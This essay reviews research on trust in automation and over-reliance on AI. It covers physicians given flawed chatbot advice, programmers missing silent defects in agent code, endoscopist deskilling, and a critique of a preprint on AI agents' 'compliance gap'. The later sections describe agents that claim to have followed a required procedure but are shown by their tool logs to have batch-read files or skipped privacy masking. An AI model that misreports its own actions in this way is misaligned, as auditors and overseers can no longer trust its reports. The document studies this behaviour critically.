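*A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) provides some evidence of what professionals want. It evaluated an AI agent that drafts software design documents at a large industrial software organisation. Before the project, employees there judged a design document largely by its author and age, which newcomers had no good way of doing. On a scoring scheme for qualities such as completeness and consistency, documents from before the project averaged 58 per cent and the agent's averaged 89 per cent, though the agent also had better templates and more background material.

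Thirteen practitioners then spent half an hour regenerating a document with the agent and gave interviews. None had unconditional confidence in the diagrams they had just watched it produce, and 11 of the 13 rejected output that no human had reviewed. They said their trust depended on how much the agent had to infer beyond the information in the repository, and on how many reliable documents they had seen it produce. In Lee and Moray's terms, the amount of inference is about process and the record of reliable documents is about performance.

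The scoring scheme didn't measure whether the software design was sound, which Klatt and colleagues report was one of the things the practitioners cared about. The practitioners had good scores for structure but no measurement of the outcome that mattered most to them, so it made sense to ask how the agent worked. Their questions don't necessarily mean that professionals refuse to trust good results until they understand the process. Thirteen interviews at one organisation, where the first author had built the system, can't show how common this attitude is. They also don't show that the practitioners ranked process above performance, since the practitioners mentioned both.

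### When results are the better guide

The case for relying on procedure is much weaker where people can measure results. If a hospital can recalculate the doses for 10,000 past orders and count how many dangerous ones each aid missed, it has little reason to prefer an aid because its pharmacists find the method easier to follow. A procedure can be familiar, lawful and carefully documented and still work badly. Doctors followed many respected procedures for generations before anyone measured patient outcomes.

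The evidence for one of Shin's best examples of the value of procedure, the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, also comes from counting outcomes. The checklist has 19 items for the surgical team to confirm. In a 2009 study of 7,688 patients at eight hospitals, complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent and deaths in hospital from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after the hospitals introduced it. Shin attributes the improvement to turning each spoken confirmation into an event that others could observe. That may be right, but the study compared patients treated before and after the change, and the checklist may have worked by reminding people of steps they would otherwise have forgotten.

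Lee and See distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from trustable automation, which people can trust to the right degree. The two goals can conflict, because the most capable system may need algorithms that are extremely hard to understand. Lee and See suggest that a simpler and less capable system may sometimes be the better choice, but they leave open how often.

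A simple aid whose process people understand can be safer than a more accurate complex one, but only if they use that understanding to catch enough of its errors. Suppose the simple aid misses 10 dangerous prescriptions in 10,000 and the complex one misses 4. Suppose also that a pharmacist catches some of the simple aid's misses, because she can follow its reasoning, but none of the complex aid's. The simple aid is safer only if she catches more than 6 of its 10 misses. In the 1993 simulator experiments, people with steady automation caught about a third of its failures. If she does no better than that, she and the simple aid will miss about 7 dangerous prescriptions, compared with 4 if she uses the complex one.

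Showing people more about a system can also raise their trust without justifying it. Lee and See cite studies in which people relied more on a system that pointed out targets when the images were more realistic, and pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. An aid that displayed a neat list of completed checks might have the same effect, whether or not it had done the checks.

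Results are a good guide when someone can check them, when there are enough of them to reveal rare failures, and when the next case resembles the earlier ones. The hospital's 10,000 recalculated doses meet all these conditions for common drugs. They are weak evidence about a new drug, and no evidence of whether the aid opened a particular patient's allergy record this morning. A sensible hospital would therefore use the outcome data to choose its aid, but would still want evidence of how the aid carried out any check whose result the hospital can't verify, or which it owes the patient regardless of the result.

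### Two questionnaires that barely agree

Researchers don't agree on how to measure trust in automation, so it is hard to know how much weight professionals give to process. Jian and colleagues developed one widely used questionnaire in 2000. They asked people to describe trust and to judge how closely various words were related to it, rather than starting from a theory of what trust rests on. The resulting questionnaire has 12 items covering trust and distrust.

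In 2017, Chancey and colleagues adapted an earlier questionnaire about trust in computers to fit the three bases of trust in Lee and See's 2004 review. They measured performance with questions about how reliable a system seemed, process with questions about how understandable it seemed, and purpose with questions about faith in it.

Researchers compared the two questionnaires using ratings from 129 undergraduates, who had all worked with the same kind of imperfect alerting system across four flight-simulator experiments. They found only a weak relationship between the two. Answers to the newer questionnaire separated into performance, process and purpose, which supports the idea that people distinguish the three. Scores on the older questionnaire's trust items predicted all three to a small or moderate degree, but scores on its distrust items predicted none. Distrust seems to differ from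 low trust, so a researcher who reverses the distrust scores and adds them to the trust scores may be mixing two different attitudes.

The choice of questionnaire can therefore change whether workload appears to affect trust. In one of the four experiments, the older questionnaire showed more trust among students with three tasks than among students with two, while the newer one showed about the same trust in both groups. In another, making the tracking task harder reduced trust on the newer questionnaire but not on the older one.

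In a third experiment, a harder tracking task lowered the students' ratings of the alerting system's performance and process but not of its purpose. The system was right 70 per cent of the time throughout and its method had not got worse, so the ratings of process evidently reflected something besides the process itself. The students may have had less attention to spare for watching the system, or they may have blamed it for a difficult session.

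None of this measures process trust in Shin's sense. The process items measure how well people feel they understand a system, not whether they believe it followed a required procedure or whether it actually did.

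## How much do professionals over-rely on today's AI systems?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how people behave when they use AI, mostly by giving them AI output with known errors and counting how many they caught. A questionnaire can record how much a doctor trusts a system, but not what she would do if it gave her bad advice. The studies' results can involve three different problems, though people tend to call them all over-reliance.

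The pharmacist accepts wrong advice when she halves the antibiotic dose because the aid tells her to. Approving the methotrexate order without working out the dose shows that she has stopped checking. After ten years of leaving the arithmetic to the aid, she might work out a dose herself and get it wrong because she has lost the skill.

Any of these can happen without the others. She may check carefully and still accept wrong advice because the evidence is ambiguous, or she may stop checking during a month when the aid makes no mistakes and so accept no wrong advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes over-reliance, a failure of judgement in a particular case, from overdependence, a lasting habit of substituting AI for one's own thinking. It notes that each can arise without the other and that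 both can lead to a loss of skill.

Researchers need different evidence for each problem. To measure how often people accept wrong advice, they must know which advice was wrong. To measure checking, they must record what people looked at or tested. To measure changes in skill, they must take the AI away and compare people's performance with how they did before they had it.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

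*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of automation bias in doctors who use a language model. The 44 physicians who took part, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

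*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given sound recommendations scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis of physicians given flawed recommendations was also right less often, by an adjusted 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

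These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors caused the entire drop, reasoning scores on the three cases that contained them must have fallen by about 28 points.

The trial measured how wrong advice affected physicians' scores, but not whether physicians had failed to check the advice or had checked it and found it convincing. All of them could consult ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. They had all received 20 hours of training, which did not prevent the problem, but without an untrained group the trial can't show whether it helped.

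Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, followed individual decisions more closely. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers, and ran it on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight language model. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then read CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and kept or changed their initial answer.

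Their accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent (67.0 to 74.5) to 82.6 per cent (80.0 to 85.2). But in 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of those 48 decisions, or 35 per cent (22 to 49). Whether they did so was strongly related to what they thought of the sources:

| The physician's view of CORA's sources | Switched to CORA's right answer after starting wrong | Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong |
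|---|---|---|
| At least one supported its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supported its answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

These physicians still checked the sources, as the study required, and nearly all of those who gave up a right answer believed that a source supported the wrong one. Relying on the sources was generally sensible. CORA's answer was right 92.9 per cent of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one source supported it, compared with 65.8 per cent when they thought that none did.

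But the last column of the table covers only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the sources at random. They told physicians to judge the sources separately from whether they believed the answer, but some physicians may have seen support in a source because CORA's answer had already persuaded them. So we can't conclude from the table that citations cause people to accept wrong answers, although that is a natural explanation.

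### Good advice that doctors ignored

Physicians in the same study lost more correct answers by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. In 171 decisions, the physician started with a wrong answer and CORA had the right one. The physician did not adopt CORA's answer in 61 of these, or 36 per cent. Physicians over-relied at almost the same rate, giving up 35 per cent of their right answers when CORA was wrong, but this happened in only 17 decisions because CORA was right much more often than it was wrong.

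Going by the published counts, CORA's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. The physicians scored 82.6 per cent with its help, so they would have done better by copying its answer every time. Similarly, in Skitka's flight simulation, students with an aid did hardly better than they would have done by always obeying it.

This is not a good reason to copy CORA in a clinic. The questions came from existing medical question sets, which a language model may have seen in training. Chanda and colleagues also tested CORA on open-ended questions from newer case reports, and with a Llama 4 model it got 62.2 per cent right. The two figures aren't directly comparable because open-ended questions are harder than multiple-choice ones, but a doctor who copied CORA on unfamiliar cases would probably be right much less than 87.5 per cent of the time.

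Other trials have also found that doctors with AI don't reliably outperform the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark paper on AI second opinions in medicine, summarises several of them. In an early trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but physicians with AI were still not clearly better than the AI alone.

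An average like this doesn't show whether doctors are rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice, since both lower the team's score. A hospital that wants to know which problem it has needs separate counts of the two, like those in the CORA study.

Most of this evidence also comes from written cases rather than live consultations, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that physicians copied what its chatbot, PreA, wrote. Physicians' notes from consultations with and without PreA did not differ significantly in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans, and a classifier could barely tell the two sets apart.

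This evidence against direct copying seems less compelling than the paper claims. If PreA's assessments were close to what the physicians would have written anyway, copying them would have left the notes looking much the same. Comparing notes is also of little use for predicting what physicians would do with a wrong assessment. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that doctors in a busy clinic behave as they do in an experiment with planted errors.

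### Programmers who checked and still missed the fault

Coding agents go further than a system that recommends a diagnosis, because they write and change the code themselves and the user decides whether to accept the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded what people do before they accept it. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent. Only 7 rated themselves as advanced, so the results may not apply to experienced professional developers.

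The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third, the researchers planted an obvious fault that made an automatic test fail. In the rest, they planted a "silent defect", so the code passed the test but did not do everything the task required. They told participants that the test covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee correct code. They do not name the language model behind the agent.

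Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 per cent. A simple calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 29 to 51 per cent, although it doesn't account for most people contributing two results. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

It would be natural to suppose that they hadn't checked. But in 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the compulsory test, such as trying the code on an example or asking the agent about it. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each of the 43 failures occurred:

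- In 6, the participant relied on the compulsory test alone.
- In 23, the participant made only a general check, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task.
- In 5, the participant tested for a plausible problem, but not the one the code had.
- In 5, the participant produced a result that exposed the defect but did not recognise it.
- In 4, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

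In one task, an agent had to write a program that added up customers' charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To catch the error, the programmer has to consider that the code might mishandle refunds, then choose numbers that would show it.

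So most of these participants accepted faulty work even though they were still checking it. The researchers could see this because they recorded the checks as well as the outcomes. Missed defects alone would have looked like complacency. However, the participants wore camera glasses in a laboratory and knew that the test was incomplete, so they may have checked more than they would at work. In interviews before the main study, several of 12 regular AI users said they accepted output with little or no checking when they were rushed or the task seemed unimportant.

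After seeing how their first three solutions performed, participants fixed 51 per cent of the silent defects in the second half of the session, compared with 28 per cent in the first half, although their confidence hardly changed. Their checks were better aimed, though no more frequent, and they were better at recognising what the results meant.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a task with an obvious fault, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. This fits the account that noticing a failure restores attention for a while. But the 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive rather than conclusive.

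### Why a high approval rate proves little

Companies that make or use software agents can easily count how often people approve an agent's proposals. In the programming study, an employer would have learned nothing about the 43 defects from that count, because participants handed in the faulty code as well as the correct code.

Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 actions, of which 10 are wrong. One programmer reads every request and refuses exactly those 10. Another reads nothing and refuses 10 at random. Both approve 99 per cent of the actions, but the first approves none of the wrong ones, while the second has about a 90 per cent chance of approving all 10. A third programmer who approves everything has an approval rate only one percentage point higher than the other two.

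To judge these programmers, someone has to find out which approved actions were wrong, for example by having a person who did not approve them check a sample. It would also help to see how approval rates change when the agent gets worse. If 100 of the next 1,000 actions are wrong, the careful programmer's approval rate will fall to 90 per cent and the others' will not change. An approval rate that stays the same while the work gets worse is much better evidence of a problem than a high rate alone.

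Approval rates that rise with experience are equally ambiguous. A user may have become careless, or may have learned which jobs the agent does well and now gives it only those. Some experienced users may stop approving actions one at a time and instead watch the agent work, interrupting when something looks wrong. They would appear to approve everything, even if they supervised the agent more closely than a beginner who clicks "yes" at every step.

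### When the AI is switched off

Some of the most direct evidence on whether AI erodes skill comes from endoscopists, the doctors who examine the inside of the bowel with a camera. Their AI marks suspected polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. It is not a language model, and is more like the aids in the older cockpit experiments.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres switched it on or off depending on the date, so endoscopists used to the AI still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared these unassisted examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced.

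Before they began using the AI, endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients examined without it. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

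The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382 (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). A heavier workload might lead endoscopists to find fewer adenomas with or without AI. The later figure leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre, so the true increase was probably larger.

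The later patients were also slightly younger and included more men, though the association with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In comments published by The Hospitalist, the researchers said that the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. One would expect some of this by chance, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do less well in the next three.

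Even if the AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong name for it. Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. They may instead have got used to the system pointing things out, and searched less carefully when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues measured what the endoscopists found, not how they searched, so they can't tell whether the doctors lost skill or searched less carefully.

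A Norwegian trial that ended in 2025 did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, with each working first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted patients in whom the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. An odds ratio below 1 in the table means endoscopists were less likely to find something after using the AI than before.

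| Group | Found something before AI | Found something afterwards, without AI | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced endoscopists | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Norway, 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists' average detection rate rose in the last phase because some of those with low rates did very few examinations, not necessarily because anyone improved. Their odds ratio is close to 1 because it adjusts for differences between endoscopists.

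The Norwegian design is stronger because the researchers planned it in advance and followed every endoscopist through all three phases. But the results don't rule out the Polish finding. The intervals for the two experienced groups overlap, and a fall of about a fifth in the odds would be consistent with both. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. If the Polish endoscopists mainly missed very small adenomas, the same lapse would not have shown up in the Norwegian results. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination in Poland hardly changed, which fits this explanation.

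Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI much. They found polyps in 26.7 per cent of patients while using it, no more than before, whereas the inexperienced group's rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent. People may not do much worse after losing a system that barely helped them. AI may even help beginners to learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the later, independent work of six endoscopists and concluded that training with AI had improved it, though six people are too few to settle the question.

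None of the studies of language models and coding agents compared people's unaided work before and after a long period of use, so they did not measure loss of skill. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues in an interview that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Ibrahim and colleagues worry that language models could erode skills more broadly than a calculator does, because people use them for writing, reasoning and judgement. They also note that forgetting some arithmetic does little harm because a calculator is nearly always right, whereas language models are not yet as dependable. These are reasons to run a study like the Norwegian one on language models, but they can't replace the results of such a study.

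### What carries over from the older research

Expertise helps, but it does not fully protect people from over-relying on AI. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference. Knowing Python helps someone see what might be wrong with the code, whereas frequent use of agents may mainly teach them how to get results from an agent.

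*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier experiment with similar results, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

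*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* suggests that training can protect people from automation bias more than this. In a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those at the higher of two training levels had about one-eleventh the odds of automation bias. With so few residents, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the paper calls for larger studies. The older finding that experienced pilots also make these errors is still the better guide for employers, since none of the recent studies found a group of experts who reliably caught every error.

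The effect of high reliability is harder to compare, because none of the recent studies used a system that almost never failed. ChatGPT's recommendations were wrong in half the cases for one group of physicians, CORA was wrong in about one decision in eight, and two-thirds of the coding agent's first attempts had a fault. Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring got worse as reliability rose. If that applies to language models, people may miss a larger share of errors at work, where errors are rarer, than in these experiments. But they may also try harder at work, because more depends on it. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks "felt low stakes", so they didn't seem to need as much effort.

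Workload probably matters as much as it did in the simulators, but the recent evidence is indirect. The interviewed AI users said they checked less when rushed, and the Polish endoscopists became much busier in the months when their detection rate fell. None of these studies randomly assigned people heavier or lighter workloads and then measured how well they caught the AI's errors, which is how Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh established the effect in 1993.

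Some of what looks like automation bias may be a general tendency to rely too much on advice, whatever its source. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians who received inaccurate advice about chest X-rays did roughly 40 per cent worse than those who received accurate advice. It made no difference whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human colleague.

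### Fluent answers and no gauge to read

Skitka's students could check the aid against gauges that were always right and on the same screen. Someone who checks a language model's diagnosis or an agent's code usually has no such reference. The answer may be partly right, and the person has to work out what could be wrong before they can look for it. Most of the programmers failed to do this. In the older experiments, reading the right gauge completed the check, but the programmers who reran the supplied example looked at the code's output and learned almost nothing from it.

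Some participants asked the coding agent to check its own work. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models tend to agree with their users and sound confident whether or not they are right, so a reassuring reply from the same agent is weak evidence that the work is correct. Agreement between the Royal Majesty's autopilot and its GPS receiver was similarly weak evidence of the ship's position.

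Fluent language plausibly makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, as many writers suspect, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. Researchers would have to give people the same wrong answer in polished and in clumsy language and compare how often they accepted each. The CORA study is some evidence that persuasive features of an answer matter, but it concerned citations, which give readers something to check as well as making an answer look authoritative.

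Open-ended answers also make omissions harder to notice. Shin gave four language models 64 written radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and a separate, dangerous finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time when asked to report all clinically significant findings. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule instead, GPT-4o mentioned it in only 8 per cent of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 per cent.

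Shin tested models, not the doctors who read their answers, so the experiment can't show how often a doctor would notice the gap. As in the methotrexate case, the user has to notice something the aid left out. The pharmacist's aid malfunctioned when it failed to warn about the dose, but a language model that describes the nodule correctly has done what the doctor asked, and its answer may look thorough. To find out what is missing, the doctor has to read the scan herself or ask a broader question, and nothing in the answer prompts her to do either.

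## Do AI systems follow the procedure they say they followed?

An auditor who can't check an AI agent's answer directly can still tell the agent how to do the work. Shin's 2026 preprint *The Compliance Gap* is about agents that agree to such instructions and then do something else. In Shin's opening example, an auditor tells an assistant to open each file one at a time with its reading tool, without using scripts or other agents. The assistant answers "Yes", then summarises all fifty files with a single batch call.

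The auditor can't see the batch call in the assistant's report. But the surrounding software records each action the agent takes in a tool-call log, which Shin compares with what the agent wrote. The verbal compliance rate is the share of sessions in which the agent claims to follow the instruction. The actual compliance rate is the share in which the log shows that it did. The compliance gap is the first minus the second, so an agent that claims to comply in 9 of 10 sessions but complies in only 2 has a gap of 70 percentage points.

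The gap is a difference between two averages, so it can hide false claims. Suppose that in 100 sessions, an agent falsely claims to have followed the procedure in 30 and follows it without saying so in another 30. The gap is zero, but 30 auditors have received a false report. Measuring how often agents mislead people therefore requires counting the false claims directly.

### Six models and fifty files

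In the main experiment, Shin gave six language models a set of fifty files and ran each model ten times under each of four framings (the wording around the request), for 240 sessions in all. Shin describes the default framing as "check these files", and the others as "as a senior auditor" (authority), "deadline tomorrow" (urgency) and "do NOT batch read" (override). The table gives the percentage of files each model read individually. The averages in the last row are calculated from Shin's figures.

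| Model | Default | Authority | Urgency | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 31 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 60 | 70 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 62 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Average | 0 | 61 | 75 | 66 |

Under the default framing, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to follow the procedure in all ten sessions but never did. Across the six models, at least 90 per cent of default sessions included a written claim of compliance. Shin again found that no agent followed the procedure in 45 sessions at three settings of the models' randomness, or in another 45 with medical, legal and educational material.

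Shin's abstract reports the default result but omits the other three columns, where the results are very different. When the prompt included a few more words, the same models read most of the files one at a time.

### Was the instruction in the default prompt?

The instruction "check these files" does not specify a method. If the default prompt contained nothing else, the agents were free to use the batch tool, and using it was a sensible choice that broke no promise. The 0 per cent would then measure what agents do when nobody has told them how to work.

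Shin describes the default framing only by that short phrase, so its full wording is unclear, and the results give mixed evidence on whether it included an instruction to follow a procedure. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to a procedure in all ten sessions, which suggests the instruction was there, because the model is unlikely to have agreed to one without being asked, unless the scoring counted a general remark such as "I'll check the files" as agreement.

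Two other results suggest that the default prompt lacked the instruction. In a separate experiment with 192 sessions, Shin put the same instruction in different places, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's message and the description of a tool. The instruction was certainly present this time, and compliance ranged from 26 per cent when it appeared in the tool description to 65 per cent when Shin repeated it. Mentioning a deadline also raised compliance from 0 to 75 per cent, which is odd because haste is a reason to use the batch tool. The increase would be easier to understand if the longer prompts stated the procedure and the default one did not.

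So the 0 per cent isn't a reliable measure of how often agents obey an explicit instruction. The override column is better evidence, because "do NOT batch read" explicitly rules out the shortcut. GPT-4o still read no files individually, and Llama 3.3 read only 10 per cent individually. The other four models read at least 90 per cent individually. Agents do sometimes ignore a plain instruction about method, but only two of the six models did so on a large scale.

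### Which steps the agents skipped

Shin also compared five kinds of procedure, including the following four. In "interleaved reporting", the agent must read a file and report what it found before reading the next. In "cross-reference", it must read three sources separately and compare them before reaching a verdict. In the privacy task, it must scan records for personal data, mask what it finds and then analyse the records. For an audit trail, it must record a reason for each decision.

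| Procedure | Average compliance | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| File reading | 0% | 0% and 0% |
| Privacy masking | 4% | 0% and 12% |
| Cross-reference | 20% | 0% and 100% |
| Interleaved reporting | 63% | 0% and 100% |
| Audit trail | 97% | 88% and 100% |

Shin's explanation is that training rewards good text. An agent produces an audit trail by writing, and readers like answers that include reasons. Opening files one at a time, or masking names before an analysis, takes extra steps and doesn't improve the final text. Interleaved reporting fits this explanation, because having to write about each file before opening the next gives the agent a reason to open them separately.

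The averages make the differences between procedures look clearer than they are. The figure for file reading comes from the default framing, so it has the same problem as before. Under the other framings, file reading averaged 61 to 75 per cent, about as high as interleaved reporting or higher. Nearly all of the cross-reference result comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which complied every time, while no other model complied more than 16 per cent of the time. The procedures also differ in how much work they take, so effort might explain the pattern as well as reward does.

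In the privacy task, the agents left out the masking in 96 per cent of 300 sessions. This result is the hardest to explain away, because Shin gave them no batch tool to use as a shortcut and the three steps were the task itself.

### High ability without integrity

Two more file-reading experiments tested whether the agents could follow the procedure at all. In one, Shin removed the batch tools from three of the models. Compliance rose from 0 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini but only to 24 per cent for Llama, for an average of 74.7 per cent. In the other, a single prompt correcting the agent mid-session led to full compliance in all 30 default sessions.

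Shin concludes from this that the agents have high ability but low integrity, using terms from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model of trust. The agents can do what they promised, since they comply when forced to, but they don't do it when left alone. In the 1995 model, ability and integrity are the trusting person's perceptions, whereas Shin uses the words to describe what the agents did. This use is closer to Simons's behavioural integrity, the match between words and deeds.

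The part of the claim about ability holds for file reading in at least two of the models. Whether the agents lacked integrity again depends on whether anyone had instructed them to follow the procedure, and neither experiment settles that. An agent without a batch tool has to open files one at a time whether or not it was told to. The correcting prompt may have been the first time the agents were told about the procedure. If it was, the 30 repairs out of 30 suggest that the agents were obedient but had misunderstood the job.

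Even on Shin's own reading, the repair makes the problem look shallower than "low integrity" implies. Shin calls the gap "a correctable default, not permanent", whereas a colleague who invents an allergy check won't become honest after one reminder from a pharmacist. In practice, though, the auditor has to notice the batch call before she can correct it.

### The first theorem and the average gap

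Shin argues that the gap is inevitable and supports this with a theorem about reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training then favours the kind of text they preferred. These people usually can't see what the model did, only what it wrote.

Suppose two agents both write "I opened each file individually", but only one of them did. A reward that depends only on the text has to score them equally, although the honest agent is more useful to the auditor. Shin generalises this to cases where the reward depends only on the text, usefulness depends only on the behaviour, and the same text is compatible with different behaviour. In these cases, some of the policies (ways of choosing what to write and do) that earn the highest reward are more useful than others.

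This part of the argument is sound, and it is a good reason to worry about training that evaluates only text. But Shin also concludes that the average gap must be greater than zero, which doesn't follow. If two policies earn the same reward, that doesn't determine which one training will produce. The theorem's three assumptions allow, for example, an agent that claims to comply in half of its sessions but complies in 70 per cent of them, which is a gap of minus 20 points.

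To derive a positive gap, the proof also assumes that the reward pushes agents towards promising compliance and that their behaviour drifts towards whatever takes the least effort. Both assumptions are plausible, but they are claims about how training turns out, which only experiments can test. In Shin's own experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 followed the cross-reference procedure every time and three other models never did, though the theorem is meant to apply to all of them.

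The theorem also doesn't cover training in which the reward depends on the log as well as the text, as Shin points out.

### The second theorem and what text leaves open

Shin's second theorem is the basis for the claim that no reader, however clever, can detect from text a gap between an agent's report and its behaviour. The theorem uses the data processing inequality, the result from information theory that processing a signal can't add information about its source. A reader who sees only the agent's report is processing that report, so she can't learn more about the agent's behaviour than the report contains.

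Shin splits the behaviour *B* into the part that someone could predict from the text *Y*, written E[*B* | *Y*], and the remainder, *D* = *B* − E[*B* | *Y*]. The theorem concerns only *D*. It establishes that text can't reveal the part of the behaviour that text leaves undetermined, which is nearly true by definition. It doesn't address the size of the predictable part, which may be large.

For example, suppose some reports quote a detail from every file and others don't. Agents that wrote the first kind followed the procedure 90 per cent of the time, and agents that wrote the second kind followed it 10 per cent of the time. A reader who knows this can judge 9 out of 10 sessions correctly from the text. But she can't tell which sessions are the exceptions within each kind, and the theorem covers only those exceptions.

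The proof also assumes that the remainder *D* is statistically independent of the text. This is a very strong assumption when the question is simply whether the agent complied. In the example, *D* is 0.1 or −0.9 for reports with details, and 0.9 or −0.1 for reports without, so its distribution changes with the text and the assumption fails. It can hold only if the text gives no information about whether the agent complied, or if it reveals the answer completely. In effect, the proof assumes what Shin wants to establish, that the text is useless. How much a reader can learn from an agent's report is an empirical question.

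### Nine raters and fifteen compliant sessions

Shin tested it by asking ten non-expert volunteers to judge whether each of 29 items from the earlier sessions showed genuine, false or partial compliance. Nine of them saw only the text. Their agreement was slight, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.13, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement.

In 15 of the 29 items, the agent had followed the procedure for at least 90 per cent of the files. The nine raters' majority verdict was not "genuine" for any of these 15. Shin presents this as what the second theorem predicts, but if the text were uninformative, the raters should sometimes have guessed right. If the majority had an independent one-in-three chance of choosing "genuine" for each item, it would miss all 15 about once in 440 tries. The raters seem to have all leaned towards suspicion, perhaps because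 their task was to look for false compliance.

The raters doubted work that had followed the instructions, which is the opposite of over-trust. The study can't be used to show that people trust agents' reports too much, because Shin's results section doesn't report how the raters classified the other 14 items, and so whether they believed false claims of compliance. The results for the 15 compliant sessions can't settle this. A group that called every session false and a group that called every session partial would both have recognised none of the compliant ones, but the first would have caught all the false ones and the second none.

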